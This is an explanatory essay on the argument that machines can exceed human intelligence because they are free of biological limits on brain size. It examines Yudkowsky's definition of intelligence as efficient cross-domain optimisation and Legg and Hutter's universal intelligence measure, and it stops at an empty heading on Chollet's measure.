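# Intelligence as cross-domain optimisation and the argument from brain size

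## What is the argument from brain size?

The argument from brain size is that machines can far exceed human intelligence because they escape the biological limits on the size, energy use and speed of brains. Intelligence here means, roughly, the ability to steer events towards goals in many kinds of situation. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on the food a person eats and send its signals along living cells. A computer does not have these limits, and engineers can build one the size of a warehouse. Proponents conclude that human intelligence is not a natural upper limit, and that machines may one day be as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

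The argument usually takes up a paragraph or a short list in a longer case about superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most capable people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills.

### Brains and AI models

A brain computes with neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where a pulse makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The usual estimate is that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly a hundred trillion synapses. An essay in the review *Inference* gives the brain's volume as about 1,300 cubic centimetres. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight and uses 20–25% of the energy the body burns at rest,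 or about 20 watts. Wnuk (2015), in *Brain Evolution*, puts the human brain at three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Very loosely, a parameter corresponds to the strength of a synapse. In training, the developer sets these numbers at random, runs the model on a mass of data and repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that reduces the error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* describes how a language model is trained first on a huge body of general data and then on a smaller, more specific set; its example model has 405 billion parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* explains that, as computing power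 gets cheaper, developers can train larger models with the same resources.

Systems range from narrow to general according to how many domains they cover. A domain is a class of problems that share structure, such as chess, dam building or chemistry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate this in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play draughts. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was more general, because a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. It still could not drive to the shop and buy milk. People can do all of these things to some standard because they have general intelligence,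 the ability to learn and solve problems in many domains, including unfamiliar ones.

### How its proponents put it

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky drew a picture of intelligence that Bostrom and others later borrowed. He writes that people in everyday life imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On his own line, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ at most by a few "engine tweaks".

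When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had imagined a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, on the right-hand side. He concedes that the image comes from science fiction and isn't evidence of anything. The two men may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky was measuring the distance between brain designs, and two brains can have similar designs even when one owner achieves far more than the other.

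Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the same institute, turned the picture into a claim about intelligence itself. In *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), he writes that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is much smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. He adopts Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly, success at reaching goals in many domains relative to the resources used. He calls the human capacity for it a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", which evolution set where it did because neurons fire slowly and a skull has to pass through a primate's birth canal. Machines don't have to fit through a birth canal, so engineers could build them on the scale of buildings or cities, and add more circuits once circuits can shrink no further.

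Muehlhauser lists other advantages machines could have besides size: faster signals, the capacity for long chains of sequential steps, better rules for forming beliefs, and access to their own code. He then makes a larger leap from arithmetic, where machines far outperform people, to technology design and general reasoning, where he sees no reason in principle why they could not do so by a similar margin.

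The same argument appears in introductory material. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, lists "sheer size" first among the advantages that AI could gain, because human heads have to fit through the birth canal, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Its article adds that evolution cannot plan ahead and that humans were merely the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is no reason to expect that design to be close to the best one. In The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel writes that everyone who ever lived has had only a "meager clump of matter" to think with, and that nobody noticed the handicap because everybody shared it.

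Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the most detailed version, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. It lists five advantages in hardware:

- the speed of the computing elements;
- the speed of communication between them;
- their number;
- storage capacity;
- a mixed group that includes reliability, lifespan and sensors.

Five more advantages are in software, including the ease of copying a program and of sharing memories between copies. Bostrom writes that skull volume and metabolism are the most obvious limits on the number of neurons in a brain, while computer hardware can grow "up to very high physical limits".

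Bostrom's best-known figure concerns signal delay. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, and nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, then no two parts can be more than 60 centimetres apart. A sphere of that width holds about 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system under the same deadline, Bostrom arrives at 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. The 0.11 cubic metres available to a biological brain would hold more than eighty human brains. On this reckoning, the skull and the energy supply, rather than signal speed, must be the main limits on the present size of the human head.

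Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on size. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of their supplement, they argue that machines could come near the physical limits in every respect in which human brains fall short of them. They focus on speed. They calculate that even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Such minds would also never sleep, and could copy themselves and trade experiences. They would have all these advantages even if the quality of their thinking were no better than a person's.

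### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is an ability to optimise across domains, and systems can have more or less of it.
2. Limits peculiar to biology hold brains down.
3. Machines escape those limits.
4. More hardware yields more of the ability.
5. What grows with the hardware is general intelligence, and not merely skill with tools.

Calling a mind "above" the human level makes sense only if minds with different strengths can be ranked. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an octopus may be better than a person at controlling eight arms, but they find it obvious that people are the more general thinkers. They admit that they have no formal theory behind this. In the supplement, they say that a mind is more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but that they cannot say how to count environments. In *Is intelligence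 a meaningful concept?*, they instead use "intelligence" as a label for a capability that people can observe, whatever process produces it. Even if nobody can define the difference between humans and chimpanzees, we need a word for it; for example, humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years, and chimpanzees have won none.

Even if minds can be ranked by intelligence, there must also be room to improve on the best human performance. Nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, and if most important problems were like that, a mind far more intelligent than Einstein would gain little from its extra intelligence. Kaj Sotala considers this possibility in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and concludes that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence within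 them.

**Biological limits.** The argument requires that brains would have grown larger or faster without the limits set by the birth canal, the energy budget and slow neurons. If human brains stopped growing because further growth brought no benefit, the size of the skull is irrelevant. The argument also requires these limits to be specific to living tissue. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, written outside the debate about AI, raises the possibility that the laws of physics keep the human brain from evolving into a more powerful thinking machine. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. A limit of that kind might also apply to a large machine.

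**Escape.** Machines have no skull, but the premise also requires that whatever constrains them instead (power, heat, the delay of signals across a building) leave them far more room than biology leaves brains. In a paper on the advantages of digital minds, Kaj Sotala takes as his baseline the minimum hardware that would give a digital mind about the processing power and memory of a human brain, and counts everything beyond it as a "hardware advantage". That minimum is unknown. For a detailed software copy of a brain, Sotala cites a most likely range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and the top of that range is ten million times the bottom.

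The argument from brain size relies on a premise about the marginal return on hardware, which is the extra ability gained from one more unit of an input such as neurons or computing power. More hardware doesn't by itself make a computer more intelligent, since a warehouse full of pocket calculators can still only do arithmetic. The return may shrink as systems grow, but it must not shrink so fast that an enormous machine is only slightly more able than a modest one. Bostrom argues that minor changes in brain volume and wiring separate humans from other apes and had major consequences, so the far greater changes open to machines will "probably" have more profound ones. Because he cites volume and wiring together, his comparison leaves open how much of the difference is due to volume. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, asks what the extra capacity would be for. Human languages tend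 to have about 30,000 common words, and although a larger brain might handle millions, he questions what all those words would be about.

"More hardware" is also ambiguous, since it could run one larger mind or many minds of the old size. Under Bostrom's definition, a company or the scientific community is not a superintelligence, although it can do things that no individual can. AISafety.info, by contrast, describes the line between many well-coordinated systems and one large system as blurry. Anyone who relies on this premise has to decide which meaning they intend, because evidence that a thousand copies get more done than one copy does not show that a model a thousand times larger would think better.

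**Human feats may show skill with tools rather than general intelligence.** A tool here is anything outside the brain or trained model that it uses to solve a problem, from pencil and paper to a search engine. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales in metal shells they designed, and credit this to "the sheer versatility of our minds". But those shells are tools, and their builders start from cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that generations have passed on and improved beyond what one person could invent. Yudkowsky himself writes in his 2008 essay that a brain must use its full power to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper and pencil.

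For the premise to be true, greater size must make a system better at learning and solving unfamiliar problems, rather than merely giving it better equipment or a bigger stock of inherited answers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar test when they advise readers to ask how much something learns, not how much it knows. In their example, two people are new to a town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the shops, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be quicker on her own errands, but only Beth can find her way to a new address or plan a route around the traffic.

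These premises are linked. If brains stopped growing because further growth no longer brought benefits, for example, that would weaken both the claim about biological limits and the claim about hardware. The argument from speed does not need all of the premises, since a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a human 10,000 times faster need not be any larger than a human mind.

### What it means for forecasts

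The argument bears on how far AI could surpass humans. If its premises hold, there is no reason to expect progress to flatten out around the abilities of the best people. A forecaster could expect that if human intelligence were close to a natural maximum, and superhuman AI would then amount to cheaper and faster experts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a small lead can be decisive, giving the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other peoples without any significant difference in brain size or architecture.

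It does not follow that any of this will happen soon. Sotala separates the question of how much more capable AI could become from the question of how easily anyone could reach that level. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in their book, which Mowshowitz quotes: "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints". Proponents often add a view about timing, which requires a further premise about the pace of progress. Muehlhauser quotes the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, whose answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans was "Yes, but only briefly". According to AISafety.info, superintelligence could come shortly after AI reaches human level.

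Yudkowsky's scale places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. We can infer from this that AI will pass very quickly from one to the other only if developers move along the scale at a steady rate and the distance between brain designs is a fair measure of how hard the next step is for a machine.

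## What does it mean to define intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation?

Yudkowsky developed his definition in a series of blog posts in autumn 2008. Optimisation is the basic quantity and the only part he gave a formula for. He added "cross-domain" to distinguish people from chess computers, and "efficient" to distinguish them from natural selection. Requiring efficiency is a problem for the argument from brain size, because a machine the size of a warehouse may be very powerful without being efficient.

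### Optimisation

In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle. The Corolla is optimised because its designers had to find one of the very few arrangements that work at least this well, though it is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible. The fewer arrangements that work at least as well as the Corolla, the more optimised Yudkowsky considers it.

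To calculate it, rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the result:

optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose an agent gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, counting the one it got, so the share is a quarter and the agent scores 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, so 20 bits means a share of about one in a million. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, Yudkowsky explains that he uses a logarithm because the shares are usually tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

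The number of bits also measures how unlikely a result this good would be if nothing were steering towards it. Yudkowsky concludes that a highly optimised result is strong evidence of an optimiser. One reader replied that this doesn't always follow. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. The reader is right about the inference, but the objection doesn't affect the score.

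The formula does not refer to a mind. Yudkowsky finds it useful to treat something as an optimiser when what will happen is easier to predict from its goal than from its inner workings. A person playing chess against Deep Blue can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. To know where the balls will stop after a billiard shot, by contrast, you normally have to work through every collision.

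### Crossing domains

Deep Blue had plenty of optimisation power in chess but none in any other domain. Yudkowsky compares it to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal builds what the other does, but a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

An agent that can cross domains has a large advantage over one that can't. If the rules had allowed it, Garry Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by knocking the computer off the table. This would have taken very little optimisation compared with examining hundreds of millions of chess positions a second, but Deep Blue had no model of tables and no way to resist. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a tiger. It can chase you if you run and wait below if you climb a tree, but it loses if you come back with poisoned meat, because it can't learn about poison.

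One reader objected that people have their own poisoned meat, such as economic bubbles and opaque mortgage-backed securities. Yudkowsky answered that selling someone a bad security is more like trying to outrun the tiger, because the victim has the abilities needed to fight back and may think of using them. Failing to see a trap is different from being unable to see it, but an outside observer would find it hard to tell which had happened.

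Yudkowsky claims that people can optimise in far more domains than bees, beavers or Deep Blue, and that they can learn new domains by observation. He does not claim that human ability is unlimited. People are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs, and the no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics rule out a mind that optimises well in every possible universe.

### Efficiency

Natural selection is also cross-domain, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. Yudkowsky nevertheless calls it "unbelievably stupid" by human standards, because it can only test designs on living creatures and keep whatever survives, while an engineer can rule out whole classes of design without building any. Yudkowsky estimates that evolution has had 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he expects human engineers would produce far better designs with the same time and number of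 experiments.

A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if we ignore the resources used, the best optimiser is usually an exhaustive search. A program that tries every possibility is certain to find the best one eventually, but no one would call it clever. Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He was also answering a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought hardware should be counted among the resources used, and borrowed the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that we should regard lines of code as lines spent rather than lines produced.

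Money raises a similar problem. The economist Robin Hanson asked how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* (2011), Muehlhauser imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would let him achieve many more of his goals in many more situations, but he doubts anyone would say he had become more intelligent. Dividing optimisation power by the resources used is meant to keep such a gift from counting as an increase in intelligence.

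### How the definition changed

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) brought the definition into an academic book about the technological singularity. They ask the reader to imagine two agents who are equally good at getting what they want, but one needs far more resources than the other. The agent that needs fewer resources seems to be optimising more intelligently, so they define intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". They hoped this would avoid the usual objections to human-centred ideas of intelligence.

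A year later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted the same formula as its working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). The post combines it with the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's summary of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. MIRI called the result "still imprecise" but defended the imprecision by comparing it to that of the term "self-driving car", since engineers made decades of progress on such cars without settling whether one that follows a buried cable should count.

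By 2025 Yudkowsky's definition no longer divided optimisation power by the resources used. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, he and Soares split the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. They compare intelligence to an engine, which can be anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion, from a rocket to a hamster in a wheel. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards, though their internal workings have almost nothing in common.

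Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a system believes an event has an 80% chance, and its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it answers honestly, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If it answers 100%, its average reward is 0.8, so it learns to exaggerate. If the reward is instead based on the logarithm of the probability, the system does best by answering honestly, and its total reward is the same whether trainers treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Steering has no such universal score, because two equally skilled generals may want opposite outcomes, so we can't judge how well an agent steers without knowing which outcome it wanted.

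Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition is a "linguistic sleight of hand" that assumes the book's conclusion. The objection is fair in one respect, because if intelligence means the ability to steer the world, then a more intelligent machine is by definition better at getting its way. But the definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a machine or whether extra hardware would help, so the argument from brain size still has to show both.

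### The conflict between efficiency and size

In a hypothetical problem, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible outcomes are ranked from best to worst. Agent A uses one unit of resources and reaches the 1,024th-best outcome. Of the 1,048,576 outcomes, 1,024 are at least this good, or one in 1,024, so A scores 10 bits. Agent B uses 1,000 units and finds the best outcome, which scores 20 bits. For comparison, a blind searcher uses one unit per guess and keeps the best of its guesses.

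| Searcher | Resources | Optimisation power | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 10 bits | 10 |
| Agent B | 1,000 | 20 bits | 0.02 |
| One blind guess | 1 | about 1.4 bits on average | about 1.4 |
| 1,000 blind guesses | 1,000 | about 10.8 bits on average | about 0.01 |

B steers further than A, and no searcher could do better than B on this problem. Yet if intelligence is power divided by resources, A is 500 times as intelligent as B. By that measure, a single blind guess is also about 70 times as intelligent as B, which is absurd.

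Dividing bits of optimisation by resources used is a problem because bits are logarithmic. The best of N random tries usually lands somewhere around the top 1/N of the ranking, so blind search gains only about log₂ N bits, plus a little under one bit on average. Doubling the number of guesses adds about one bit and roughly halves the bits per unit of resource. A smarter search will do better, but to keep this ratio constant when its hardware doubles, it has to double its bits. Starting from 10 bits, that means going from a one-in-a-thousand target to a one-in-a-million target. Once a searcher has found the best outcome, using more resources only lowers the ratio.

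This is awkward for the argument from brain size, in which extra hardware counts as an advantage. Under the definition several of its proponents adopted, more hardware need not make a machine more intelligent, and may make it less so. Brains use so little power that a data centre starts far behind on this ratio. When Muehlhauser asked for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, a reader objected that if the formula covers all resources, AIs could not become more intelligent simply by adding hardware, which is "arguably their strongest advantage over humans". Bacteria might even be smarter than people, because they use almost nothing, although they achieve very little. Another commenter suggested writing that AIs would have more optimisation power instead of more intelligence.

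### Three possible repairs

One repair is to compare agents only when they have equal resources. Yudkowsky moved towards this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reply to Hanson in which he admits that dividing by total resources is "handwaving". He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion floating-point operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are identical, but he suspects that the second mind has the better design. In a blind search, doubling the number of guesses would have raised 40 bits only to about 41, which supports his suspicion. He concludes that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which we can rank some pairs of minds but not all.

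We could also compare each agent with blind search. In the example above, A does about 8.6 bits better than a blind searcher with the same budget, and B does about 9.2 bits better. By this measure the two agents are nearly level, which seems fairer than a factor of 500. But it measures only how well they search, and leaves out the benefit of having more resources to search with. If we hold every resource equal, we also remove the advantage of size.

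To avoid this problem, the reader who raised the case of the bacteria proposed separating internal resources from external ones. When a larger brain makes a person more capable than a dog, we call the person more intelligent, but we don't say the same of someone whose larger bank account makes them more capable than another person. On this view, we should hold constant the actions open to the agent and what it can observe, and count its hardware as part of the agent. Someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the examiner is then no cleverer than someone who has to solve it properly, while a mind with more processors may well be cleverer. Another commenter doubted that the boundary was clear. Hands allow a brain to take more actions, but they also help a person solve problems that have nothing to do with hands, because they let the person make notes.

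Another repair, proposed by a commenter on the draft, is to replace the single ratio with a function and use the word "intelligence" for the whole function, which gives the optimisation power an agent gets from each level of resources. The commenter complained that under simple division, a person with so much money that more hardly helps would become stupider with every further gift. A different commenter replied that only the resources needed for the task should count. If you can solve a problem for five dollars and I give you a million, you can still solve it for five. This reply deals with idle money and idle processors, but not with a warehouse of computers all running to gain a few more bits.

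Curves can cross, so they may not give a single ranking. Suppose that A reached only 12 bits with 1,000 units, and that B reached only 5 bits with one unit. A would then be better on a small budget and B on a large one, and it is not obvious which we should call more intelligent. For the argument from brain size, though, we need the curve, because its slope is the marginal return on hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made these returns the key issue. He asked how much cognitive work people or machines get from investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and how far that work could then produce still better minds. He proposed that the different sides formally write down their return-on-investment curves.

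The simplest repair is to drop "efficient", as Yudkowsky and Soares did in practice in 2025. One reader of the original posts had argued that this better fits how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent". If a supercomputer thinks like a child in third grade and a phone thinks like a child in second grade on a thousandth of the resources, most people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. Another reader thought "efficient" was redundant, because many real problems come with a deadline or a budget, and a consistently wasteful agent will do badly on them even if the definition doesn't mention efficiency.

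That second argument works only if the test problems account for the resources used. Otherwise the difficulties that led Yudkowsky to add "efficient" return, and exhaustive search again counts as highly intelligent, as does anyone who comes into money. One of his readers gave the example of a village idiot who would gain more optimisation power than Einstein by learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account.

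The version that best suits the argument from brain size doesn't divide by resources used, but keeps the distinction between internal and external resources. On this version, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it can steer outcomes further towards its goals in many domains when both have the same money, equipment and information, however much hardware its thinking requires. This is a claim about power, and doesn't imply that the machine is better designed than a brain or that running it would be worth the cost.

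### Objections to the measure

Even without the division, the number of bits depends on how we count outcomes. A commenter called Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In one task, no two neighbouring digits may differ, which leaves only the string of all zeros and the string of all ones. In the other, the string has to sound pleasant when a computer plays it as a music file. Success on the digit task scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings will do. Success on the music task scores fewer, because many more strings sound pleasant. Yet composing music is harder than the digit task, which a program of a few lines can do.

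Yudkowsky replied that the digit task seems easy only because a person sees the short program at once. A mind that guessed at random, and learnt only whether each guess had succeeded, would find the digits harder than the music. He regards "impressiveness" as a more complicated idea that we have to build on top of optimisation, since it depends on who is searching. Another commenter answered that the digits would still be much easier if the searcher received a graded mark for each attempt. Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but it limits the measure's use. We can use bits to compare two agents on the same problem, but they show little about which of two different problems took more intelligence.

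*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 survey of proposals, replaces the simple count with a default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. This also works for continuous outcomes, which can't be counted. In the comments, a reader imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but a simple count gives the first vastly more bits. A default distribution can account for circumstances, such as tacos being easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. The reader replies that choosing the right default is "the entire problem", because we would already have to know how hard each outcome is to reach.

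Another objection, which Hanson raised in general form, is that we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some set of preferences. If you toss a coin 30 times, the exact sequence that comes up had a chance of about one in a billion, so somebody who claims that a mind wanted that sequence can credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that assuming a mind must help us to describe or predict events more briefly than we could without it. Assuming a mind that wanted the coin sequence doesn't help, because we would have to spell out all 30 tosses to say what it wanted. We don't need a mind to explain a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any description of the coin's wishes.

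This answer works well when a goal is simple and stable, but is less helpful when preferences are circular. In evolution, one gene variant may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't describe such a process as optimising while it is cycling. A commenter argued that people often have circular preferences too, as when they tire of security, seek adventure and then want security again. Others replied that this may be a consistent taste for variety, since a prisoner offered food, water or a good book every few hours would be foolish to choose the same thing each time.

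Solved games seem to be a further difficulty, but on Yudkowsky's measure a problem is still an optimisation problem once somebody knows how to solve it. Programmers have written a program that plays provably correct draughts from the opening position. On his measure, it is the most powerful draughts optimiser there could be, even though its moves are deterministic. Yudkowsky brought up this example himself to show that if we judge optimisation by how much effort it seems to take, we end up saying that draughts no longer requires any, and that the program follows its rules as water runs downhill.

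The formula can also give a very low score to a very capable agent. One reader described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. Only two outcomes matter, so the AI can score about one bit at most. It would get the same score even if it vaporised the coin and then enclosed the sun in solar collectors to power a search for proof that the coin was really gone. We can deal with this by testing agents on many goals, since a single easy goal can't show how powerful an agent is.

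### Hanson's alternative

Hanson thought Yudkowsky had the wrong kind of formula. Economists describe a factory or firm by a production function, which gives its output as a function of all its inputs, and then ask how much the output changes when one input changes. Hanson proposed treating minds the same way. He wrote that the hard part is grouping tasks and inputs sensibly, and in particular deciding which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence". Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ, but he did not see how to extend this to arbitrary systems.

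Yudkowsky replied that production functions work best for things we can add up and exchange, such as tonnes of steel, whereas a second copy of a scientific hypothesis is worth almost nothing. Economists deal with this by using market prices, but he pointed out that this just leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and a society with stupid hedge funds will value things badly. He also used the example of paying a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund to argue that we can't learn much about other minds from the market value of human IQ.

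Yudkowsky shows that Hanson's approach needs a way to value the output, and counting bits is one attempt to do this without prices. But Hanson is right that we learn very little by dividing by a single total for "resources", and Yudkowsky concedes this. Hanson's question about inputs also matters for the argument from brain size, because if a larger machine does better, we still need to know how much of the improvement came from its size and how much from its algorithms, data or equipment.

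### Later attempts

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of the outcomes. If an agent gets the second-best of three outcomes, it scores about 0.6 bits whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Most people would want to give the agent more credit when the outcome is close to the best.

The natural remedy is to use utilities, which are numbers that express how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. But the scale of these numbers is arbitrary. If you add 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiply them all by 5, it will make the same choices, so a good measure should give it the same score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from that of the worst outcome, which solves the problem of scale. But adding an even worse outcome to the list then changes the score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

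The survey also considers a result by John Wentworth, who showed how to turn an agent's utilities into a probability distribution. The action with the highest expected utility is then the one whose results take the fewest bits to describe using that distribution. This doesn't solve the problem of measuring optimisation with utilities, because the difference in bits between two actions is just the difference in their expected utility. Doubling the utilities doubles the difference in bits, so the scale is still arbitrary. The survey leaves the problem open.

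Measuring intelligence across domains would also require combining scores from different problems. In a footnote, MIRI suggests averaging an agent's optimisation power over a standard set of goals and environments, with a penalty for resource use. The average could be weighted towards the goals and environments people care about, such as doing science rather than painting abstract art, or succeeding in our solar system rather than inside a black hole. Someone would have to choose those weights, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two minds.

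## Is there a general ability that a system can have more or less of?

The weights for different goals and environments need not depend on what people care about. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give more weight to problems that are simpler to describe. The AI researcher François Chollet later proposed giving credit for learning quickly rather than for existing skill. Both measures assume that one system can be more generally able than another, which some researchers deny.

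### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter drew on ten earlier definitions, mostly by psychologists, to summarise intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action.

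In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The framework covers almost any game, puzzle or exam, because the rewards define the goal.

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

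- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
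- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial that continues it with 58 fits the data equally well, but people choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and 10 is the answer counted as correct on intelligence tests. A complex environment can still be easy, since one with an immensely complicated structure could give the full reward whatever the agent does.

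Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game that takes one bit to describe, a maze that takes two and a card game that takes three. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that plays the coin game perfectly and earns nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores slightly more, 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525. Now suppose the maze takes three bits to describe instead of two. Its weight falls to 1/8 and the generalist's score drops to 0.45, so the specialist now scores higher, although neither agent has changed.

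This can happen because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. Ten extra bits add little to a million-bit description, but they can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the environments with the shortest descriptions weigh the most. If two agents are closely matched, the choice of language could decide which one ranks higher.

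The measure gives sensible rankings when agents are very different. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below a crude learner that records its observations, actions and rewards, and then usually repeats whatever has brought the best reward. Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in chess, but chess has a small weight, and the crude learner gets some reward in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter then improve the crude learner by giving it a longer memory and letting it plan further ahead. In an imaginary playground, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and on the next turn get sixteen times what resting would then earn. The rewards halve each turn, so an agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that keeps climbing earns 1/3. An agent that considers only the next reward will choose to rest. Extra hardware can provide memory and planning,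 so this supports the idea that a larger system could be more intelligent. However, they warn that with more complex agents it is usually hard to prove which one scores higher.

Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling input from the human senses, so they wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms. No one can calculate the answer, because no program can work out K for every environment. They regard this as a problem for testing rather than for the definition. Mathematicians, they note, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

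The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before each action. No computer could run it. Unlike Yudkowsky's ratio, the formula ignores the resources an agent uses, so a large machine's score isn't reduced for using a warehouse full of processors.

### Chollet's measure

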